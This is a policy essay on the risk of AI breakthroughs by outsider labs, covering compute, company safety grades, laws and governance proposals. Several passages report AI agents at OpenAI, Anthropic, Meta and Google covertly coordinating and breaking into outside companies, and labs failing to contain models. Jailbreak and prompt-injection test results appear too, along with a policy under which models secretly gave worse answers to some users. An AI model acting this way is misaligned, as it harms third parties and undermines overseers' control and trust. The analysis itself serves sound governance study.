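The best-equipped neolabs can expect hundreds of megawatts, while most academics work with a handful of chips. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, who typically had one to eight chips for a project. Only about a tenth could use H100s, then the standard chip for large models. The team also calculated that, with careful engineering, four chips could train a billion-parameter model in 18 days. The model's original developers had used 64 chips for three days.

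National supercomputers offer more computing power. Britain's largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. That is less than half a percent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Running at the usual 40 percent of full speed, the whole machine could repeat the experiments in the original transformer paper in about 20 seconds and do the computation behind the median 2024 innovation on Barnett's list in about 15 hours. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 17 months. In practice many projects share the machine, so academics can test most new ideas on it but can't build a frontier model.

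Academic work on continual learning could matter because it addresses the weakness Byrnes stresses most, that a language model's discoveries never enter its weights. Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that standard networks facing one new task after another gradually lose the ability to learn, until they do no better than a network with a single layer. The team fixed this in its experiments by constantly resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Nobody has shown that this method would let a large language model keep learning for years, but the experiments were cheap enough for a university, and any company can try it.

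Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing and the company Ant Group built LLaDA, a 2025 model that applies diffusion, the method behind many image generators, to text. It starts with a passage in which every word is hidden and fills in the words over several rounds, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. With 8 billion parameters, it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. Training took about 130,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $390,000 at $3 per chip-hour. LLaDA still uses a transformer, so large labs could adopt diffusion without replacing much else.

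### Britain buys a share

The British government has chosen to back a neolab, Ineffable, rather than build its own. In April 2026 it launched a £500 million fund called Sovereign AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company*, and Ineffable was among the fund's first investments. The fund hasn't disclosed how much it put in, but it typically invests £1 million to £10 million, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. The state-owned British Business Bank invested another $20 million, IFA Magazine's *British Business Bank and Sovereign AI invest into AI superintelligence company* reports.

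Together, these sums are probably about 3 percent or less of what Ineffable raised, so the government is a minor shareholder with little power to direct the research. Sovereign AI (2026) also lists access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas, which are more unusual contributions than money. Six other startups will get time on the same national computing network that academics use.

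### China's state laboratories

China's government was supporting alternatives to language models before language models were widely known. The State Council's 2017 national AI plan lists brain-inspired computing and swarm intelligence among its priorities for basic research. The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 name "embodied intelligence" (robots with AI) and brain–computer interfaces as industries to develop. Neither document rules out language models, which many robots now use.

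In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined government announcements, research papers and public statements by leading Chinese scientists. They concluded that China invests in language models while also pursuing other routes to general AI, including some based on the brain. They warn that American and European companies, which have concentrated on language models, may be badly placed to adapt if the models disappoint.

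The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is the clearest example. It opened in 2020 with government support under Zhu Songchun, who had spent much of his career in the United States. Zhu compares language models to parrots, which need a lot of material to repeat, and would rather build something like a crow, which can solve an unfamiliar problem after seeing very little. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated child that sets itself small tasks such as wiping up spilled milk.

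This is good evidence that Chinese officials and scientists take other approaches seriously, but not that those approaches are close to succeeding. Statements of ambition don't show how much money each approach gets, and scientists who want funding have reason to argue that the popular approach will fail. Tong Tong is a demonstration in a simulated home, and no state laboratory has publicly shown a new approach that rivals language models in general ability. Secret work could be further along, though a state that wanted to hide a promising approach probably wouldn't promote it in public plans.

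### Chinese companies and their chips

DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, funded by a hedge fund and by private investors respectively. They are subject to Chinese law and may receive government help, but they choose their own research. Both mainly improve transformers, for example through DeepSeek's compressed attention and Moonshot's use of the Muon optimizer. They are better placed to use the existing approach to catch up with the leading labs than to replace that approach.

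That route requires chips. American law restricts their sale to China, so Chinese companies rent many of them in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

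The estimate is a worst case for Moonshot. The US government could grant some licences, data centres could find ways around the rule, and a company that wants looser controls has reason to emphasise the damage. Such a delay would also mainly affect large training runs. About half of the innovations on Barnett's list would have been possible with eight H100s, so Moonshot's researchers could keep inventing and publishing methods, though companies with more chips would be the first to use them at full scale.

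## Would outsiders be less careful than the leading labs?

An outsider's breakthrough is more dangerous than a leading lab's only if the outsider takes fewer precautions. Published evidence shows that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and other large outsiders take fewer precautions than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. There is little published evidence about the neolabs. The three leading labs have also loosened their safety promises and, in 2026, lost control of some of their own AI agents.

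### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, three of which appear below. On the overall scale, 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

| Company | Overall score | Testing for risks | Safety framework | Existential safety |
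|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three safety-focused labs score about 2.3 on average, and the six outsiders about 0.75. Much of the difference comes from testing. The leading labs look for dangerous abilities in versions of their models that don't refuse requests, pay people who find flaws, and bring in outside testers. Anthropic, for example, lists the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the evaluator METR. The graders found little or nothing to assess at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

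Anthropic and OpenAI are also the only two of the nine that have published a whistleblowing policy. The panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams, but found no evidence of a meaningful one at Elon Musk's xAI.

The gap is smallest in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. This area matters most for this worry, and the leading labs do better in it than the outsiders, but not well. The gap is small partly because no grade is lower than an F. But the panel also found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

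The panel also found that none of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which checks whether people with the model do better at a dangerous task than people without it. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using the model widely before outside testers finished their work.

Outside scrutiny of the leading labs has since increased. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* reports that in October 2026 the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors the next month. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

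### What silence can mean

A company may take precautions without publishing anything about them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor safety from poor disclosure. Disclosure is itself one of the six areas in which it grades companies, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey.

A company's silence about safety should count against it more if a careful company in the same position would usually speak up. Suppose 80 percent of careful companies would publish a safety framework, but only 20 percent of careless ones would. Silence then quadruples the odds that a company is careless. But if a company hides nearly everything it does, its silence about safety is almost no evidence of carelessness, because it would probably be silent even if it were careful.

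Mistral and Zhipu AI provide stronger evidence because they broke a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing a framework by early 2025. In June 2026, the institute found no published framework from either company. They may have internal frameworks, but those would not meet the commitment to publish.

xAI has published a framework, but it names nobody with the authority to stop a release, and the panel called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The panel also cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale. Meta is harder to classify. It has a framework and has begun to engage with severe risks, so it arguably meets the definition of a safety-focused lab, though its grades are well below those of the other three.

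Chinese rules already require companies to take some safety measures, mostly concerning content and users' rights. The panel thought these rules explained much of what Chinese companies do, and called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI. A company may have no framework of its own, but others in China do. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published one with warning levels and red lines for severe risks. DeepSeek added safety tests of its R1 model to the *Nature* version of its paper, eight months after releasing the model.

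The index doesn't cover any of the neolabs. Reflection AI, which builds open-weight models, said in its October 2025 funding announcement that it would assess models' abilities and risks before releasing them, but this statement of intent gives the public little to check. Small companies can do more. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic, so at least nine outsiders have one. They include Magic, a coding startup that published its policy in 2024.

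### How the models behave

Evaluators can test a released model even if its developer discloses nothing. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. When they planted malicious instructions in the material an agent was working with, agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on the American models.

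Those models are now old, and CAISI isn't neutral, because it belongs to the department that enforces American chip controls on China. But newer evidence fits the same pattern. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that leading models differ widely in how safely they behave as agents, and that open-weight models do worst.

Refusals matter less once a developer releases a model's weights, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer can't recall released weights, and that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it. The paper found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to release. Meta, for instance, released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment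 under its own framework.

These tests mostly measure how easily a customer can misuse a model. They don't show whether the developer would notice if it began to lose control of a much more capable system, which is the greater fear about a new paradigm.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally implied that the company would stop developing and releasing more capable models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. It kept its existing safeguards, but changed protection against theft by the most capable states from a requirement for itself to a recommendation for the whole industry.

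Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund note that a footnote had always let the company relax its standards if a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe, and that the company broadened this exception in 2024. Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

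Anthropic justified the change by pointing to less careful developers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy adds that this situation has not arisen yet. Anthropic also thought the old rules rewarded the company for deciding that a model had not reached a dangerous level, because admitting that it had could be very expensive.

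In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that also covers some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the new policy doesn't require Anthropic to do anything before it releases a model.

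The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if their main competitors, including those in China, paused at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

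Careless outsiders can do harm without making a breakthrough. If the leading labs set their standards partly by what their rivals do, one company that takes few precautions gives the others a reason to take fewer. A leading lab can also use careless rivals as an excuse for taking fewer precautions, and people outside the lab have trouble telling when it is doing so.

### Break-ins and doubts inside the labs

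In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside companies from environments that were supposed to be secure.

Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt to hide it. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models, and *The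 Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

These incidents are good evidence that the leading labs' containment can fail, but they don't show that outsiders are safer. A company appears on such a list only if it tests its models' hacking skills, notices the failure and admits it. A developer that did none of these things would have no incidents listed. Meta's incident also shows that the problem isn't confined to the three safety-focused labs.

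Precautions also have to keep up with what a system can do. A lab with good precautions and a very powerful model may be more dangerous than a careless group with a weak one. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had struggled in internal tests to contain or control the unreleased models that worry their staff. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

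OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had already resigned in September over the risk of human extinction, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

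### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a coalition of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

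The signatories include Nobel laureates, safety researchers, advocates of open models and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. These groups rarely agree on anything about AI. Only a few signatories have competing interests, among them Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is doubtful, because the company announced the change and explained it at length. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, though the Future of Life Institute's panel, judging evidence up to June, had credited the company with generally positive engagement on regulation.

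The statement describes Anthropic's rivals as part of the same race and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as the careful one. It doesn't claim that anyone else is safer. The Future of Life Institute's safety index ranks Anthropic first, with a C+, yet the institute's chair, its president and one of the index's seven graders signed the statement. The ranking and the signatures are consistent, because Anthropic can be more careful than its competitors and still not careful enough, as that grade roughly implies.

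### The argument for careful labs at the frontier

Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless of what any one company does, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than less careful ones. A leading lab can study the strongest models, and competitors may copy its practices. Evidence for this influence includes the 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and the state and European laws that Williams and Freund say built on those frameworks.

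The bet could fail because adding another strong competitor also makes everyone else hurry. It succeeds only if the lab's better practices reduce the danger by more than its presence in the race increases it, and nobody has measured either effect. The lab's example led other companies to adopt safety frameworks, and it may now be leading them to adopt weaker ones.

Some critics reject the idea that a few careful companies should lead. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but argues that safety comes from many people finding and correcting mistakes, as in medicine and aviation. He points to a policy under which Anthropic's models could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

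This is a good argument for letting more outsiders study AI, and outsiders did catch that mistake. It is a weaker argument for letting more of them build the most dangerous systems. Aviation became safer partly because investigators could learn from one crash before the next, but a bad enough AI accident might not leave that chance.

### Outsiders who want safer designs

Some outsiders left the mainstream because they thought it was too dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop attention in Montreal, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to work on what he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he and colleagues wrote that year, describes a system that would have no goals and take no actions. One part would produce theories to explain what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities.

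Developers could use such a system to supervise an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that chance was too high. If this works, a breakthrough at LawZero would make other people's systems safer too.

Accurate predictions are useful for almost any purpose, including harmful ones. Someone could ask the system to predict the results of a thousand actions, then carry out the one that best served their aims. A short program that repeated these steps would make the harmless predictor part of an agent. LawZero's good intentions would therefore protect people only while LawZero, or someone equally careful, controlled the method.

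Safe Superintelligence said when it launched in 2024 that it would advance its technology as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Its plan to sell nothing until it has a safe superintelligence frees it from pressure to release products early. But without released models, the company cannot learn from the flaws that customers and outside testers would find, and the public cannot check whether safety is ahead. Another outsider, Yann LeCun of AMI Labs, argues that his designs would be easier to control because developers could build fixed limits into how the system plans.

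Any of these groups might be more careful than the leading labs, but they would have fewer tested precautions to borrow. Much current safety work relies on features of language models, such as the steps a model writes out before it answers, which researchers can read. A system that learns and plans without words would need other methods, and a small team might have to invent them while its system was improving quickly.

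### Why a few careless groups are enough

Even if groups are careful on average, that offers little protection when a single group can cause the harm. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) by considering several people who can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous method. Each person honestly estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, but each estimate contains some error.

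If several groups could each take a harmful action, most will realise it is harmful and hold back. But it takes only one to go ahead, so the outcome depends on whichever group is most overoptimistic. The harm can occur even if no group is selfish or reckless.

If *n* groups decide independently, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

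If ten groups each independently have a 5 percent chance of making the wrong decision, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

| Number of groups | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

The number of groups matters about as much as how careful they are. Halving the number from ten to five cuts the risk from 40 to 23 percent, and halving each group's chance of a mistake has almost the same effect. When an inventor publishes a method that needs little compute, the number of groups that can use it may jump from one to hundreds.

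The formula overstates the risk if the groups tend to make the same decision. If all ten followed the same expert's advice, the chance would be only 5 percent. Real groups read each other's work and may consult the same AI models, so the true figure is probably between 5 percent and the formula's result.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer to the group's judgement. If the ten groups acted only when a majority independently favoured acting, the chance of a mistake would fall below three in a million. But a majority can also block something valuable that only a few people understand.

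Physicists faced this problem in 1939, as Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results. Within days, German scientists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives. Scientists normally published what they found, so Joliot wasn't careless by the standards of the time.

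### How a close race affects precautions

In the curse, each group's carefulness is fixed, but competition can change it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

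Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much they mind losing to that rival.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival does better by cutting corners whenever

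*s* > Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without tempting its rival to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, this maximum is 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If a breakthrough by the rival cuts the lead to 0.1, the maximum falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. An outsider's discovery can thus make the leading lab less careful, whatever the outsider's own standards are.

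Armstrong and his co-authors also find that additional teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities. The second finding seems to count against publishing progress figures, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in late 2026. But the teams in the model can't negotiate, whereas OpenAI published its figures partly to encourage shared safety measures.

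The percentages depend on assumptions that often fail. Real companies release one model after another and can learn from smaller accidents, such as the break-ins of 2026, whereas the model assumes a single race with one winner. Precautions don't always slow a company down. Learning from human feedback, for example, made language models both easier to control and easier to sell. A large lab that falls behind can also copy or buy the outsider's method instead of skipping precautions. The model also ends with the first powerful AI, so it leaves out anyone who copies the method a year later.

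The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their AI is. Real developers disagree about this, and the index's graders found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the most severe risks. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary may skip precautions even without a race.

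## What could reduce the risk?

Laws can require precautions only from the developers they cover. The main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States use training compute to determine which models they cover, and the American state laws also use the developer's revenue. A small company with an efficient new method could fall below both thresholds.

### Whom the laws miss

| Law | Models covered | Developers with the main duties |
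|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the European Commission designates | Any provider of such a model |
| California's SB 53 | Foundation models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Foundation models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |

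Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, presumes that a model above the limit has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. According to another law firm, Pinsent Masons, the developer must tell the EU's AI Office within two weeks but can argue that its model is an exception. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

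California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 within months, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is 40 percent of the European limit and 4 percent of the American one. The European Commission could still designate such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it would first have to notice that the model was dangerous.

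Most of California's duties would not apply to Safe Superintelligence, even if it trained a model well above 10²⁶ FLOP. It has nothing on sale, so its revenue is presumably far below the $500 million threshold. Its investors' revenue would count only if they controlled the company. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but not publish a framework or send the state its risk assessments. It would also have to publish basic facts about any model it released, but it has no plans to release one soon.

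New York's law has further gaps. The text from the New York State Senate exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium, however much compute they use. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. An earlier version also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature removed that clause, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

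Both state laws define a foundation model as one trained on "a broad data set". Ineffable Intelligence intends to build a system that learns everything from its own experience. A lawyer could argue that such a system has no broad data set, so the laws don't cover it.

These laws therefore mainly address the risk from well-funded outsiders, and only once those developers have a large income. Lowering the limits would cover more outsiders, but also much harmless research. The median 2024 innovation on Barnett's list took about 10²³ FLOP, so a limit low enough to cover a very efficient breakthrough would also cover many ordinary experiments.

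Political pressure in Europe has mostly been to raise the limit instead. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher limit to spare local companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, although tens of models were about to pass the limit.

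California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law. The state must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But the review's stated purpose is to keep the definitions focused on the frontier and on "well-resourced" developers, so it may not help with outsiders.

Congress might replace the state laws. A Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A House draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

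### Stopping the research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes much lower limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with today's understanding. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

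Anyone with more than 16 H100s or equivalent chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, power use, inspections and intelligence work, and track new ones from the factory. Countries outside the agreement would have trouble buying chips, and the coalition could use sanctions or stronger measures against anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

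These limits would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, but they would not stop a small team from making a breakthrough with only a few chips. Byrnes imagines a team training a human-level system on ten H100s in a couple of weeks. If the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed, that would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the amount that would need approval. Sapient trained its language model on exactly 16 H100s, using about 10²¹ FLOP.

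The MIRI team therefore wants to restrict research as well. It calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. If methods keep improving threefold a year, in a little over four years a week of training on those chips would achieve what two years of training achieves now. A sudden advance could bring the same gain with less warning, and a different paradigm might need very little compute from the start.

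The draft agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. An international body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. It could extend the rules beyond machine learning, for example to brain-inspired AI. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

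To enforce this, governments would interview AI researchers, track where they work, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

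This risk mostly concerns people other than those 5,000. An outsider with an unusual idea might never have worked at a top company, and the team estimates that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban would still deter most people by making it harder to find funding, colleagues and an audience. But careful researchers would be the most likely to obey it, so those who carried on in secret would probably be less careful than average.

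Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, concludes that limits on compute would need to be combined with legal measures, because many innovations require so little compute. He also warns that a shortage of compute could push researchers towards methods that need less of it. Limits on compute alone might therefore encourage the kind of discovery a small team could make.

The proposal acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for it, and that it would mean giving up useful AI, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It argues that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could have unrivalled power.

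### The cost to open science

Konwinski, who opposes leaving advanced AI to a few companies, points out that the internet could have become a closed system run by large telephone and computer companies. People like Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee made its foundations open instead, so others could build on them without asking permission. Konwinski wants a research commons for AI, with public and charitable money, enough compute to work at the frontier, and access to the best models.

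A commons could reduce the risk from outsiders by giving them a reason not to work in secret and colleagues who might notice a danger, but it could also increase the risk. Konwinski hopes that researchers with less money than the large labs would find "breakthrough architectures" that those labs overlook, and an open institution would normally publish them. This is very close to the published-idea version of the worry, though Konwinski regards it as a benefit.

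Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, suggest a compromise in which independent institutions work at the frontier, train researchers and advise governments, but don't have to release every model or reveal every method. Trusted outsiders whom the labs didn't choose could study a model's inner workings under secure conditions. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this to medicine, where regulators and outside scientists check a company's drug before it goes on sale.

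This is the more promising model for handling a dangerous idea, because it allows outside scrutiny without publication. But it would need a lot of money, and somebody would still have to choose the trusted researchers.

### Voluntary restraint and help

Developers and researchers can hold back a dangerous method before any law requires it. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

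In 2022, the AI company Conjecture published a policy for deciding who could learn about its sensitive discoveries. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a 2024 dissertation, criticises the policy for leaving these decisions to one coordinator and not explaining how much secrecy each kind of technology needed. The dissertation found no other company with an explicit policy of this kind.

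OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 shows how little time withholding a model can gain. In February 2019 the company described the model but held back the full version for fear of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. OpenAI had not withheld the method, so others knew what to build. Withholding a method should gain more time, unless somebody else is close to finding it.

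Someone who finds a dangerous method could also tell a government or other developers before publishing it. Security researchers routinely do this with software flaws, often giving a company about 90 days to fix the problem. AI researchers have no established equivalent for new training methods. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models too, but it doesn't set up a way to report discoveries. The MIRI proposal would require each country to create a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries.

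Early disclosure would help most when the breakthrough is an idea that someone publishes, because it would give people time to prepare. But a powerful training method can't be patched like a software flaw, and the people who receive the warning might use the method themselves. After Leo Szilard failed to keep research on chain reactions secret in 1939, he helped warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States eventually built its own.

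Safety help would be useful to a new lab that wanted to be careful but didn't know how. A leading lab or a government institute could offer it testers, tools for monitoring AI agents, and advice on protecting its systems from theft. Smaller companies already get some help indirectly by copying the large labs' safety frameworks. Direct government help has been less common. Caputo noted in early 2025 that the American AI Safety Institute had mostly worked with frontier companies.

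Governments can offer a startup something it wants and ask for safety measures in return. Britain, for example, could ask for safety tests in exchange for time on its supercomputers. The main objection to advising startups on safety is that good engineering advice may also help them move faster. A secretive startup may also refuse help from a competitor, so an independent institute is a better choice to provide it.

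The help would do less good if existing safety methods didn't work on a new kind of system. A few researchers are trying to prepare for this. Byrnes works on how to give a brain-like AI motives that would make it safe, and Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is designing a system without goals of its own. This work could help with all three versions of the worry, provided the breakthrough resembles what the researchers expected. The researchers may also have to work out how such a system would learn, which could help someone build one.

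### Preparing for a breakthrough from anywhere

Governments could look for new methods as well as large clusters of chips. Caputo recommends that regulators monitor algorithmic innovation, along with data and the compute that models use when answering. A small team of experts could read new papers and test the surprising results, as ARC Prize did with Sapient's puzzle-solving model.

Most alarms raised by a team that screens papers for dangerous ideas would be false. Suppose one paper in 10,000 contains such an idea, and the team would flag that paper 90 percent of the time but also flag 1 percent of the harmless ones. For every 10,000 papers, it would flag about 100 harmless ones. The screening might still be worthwhile, since testing every flagged paper would cost about $1 million at $10,000 per experiment.

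Monitoring papers works best when the breakthrough idea is published, but it doesn't directly reveal secret projects. It could also miss an idea whose early results look unimpressive, as Byrnes expects them to. For secret projects, governments could require companies that rent out chips to identify their customers. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* suggests letting people rent a limited amount of computing power anonymously and asking for their identity or purpose above that limit.

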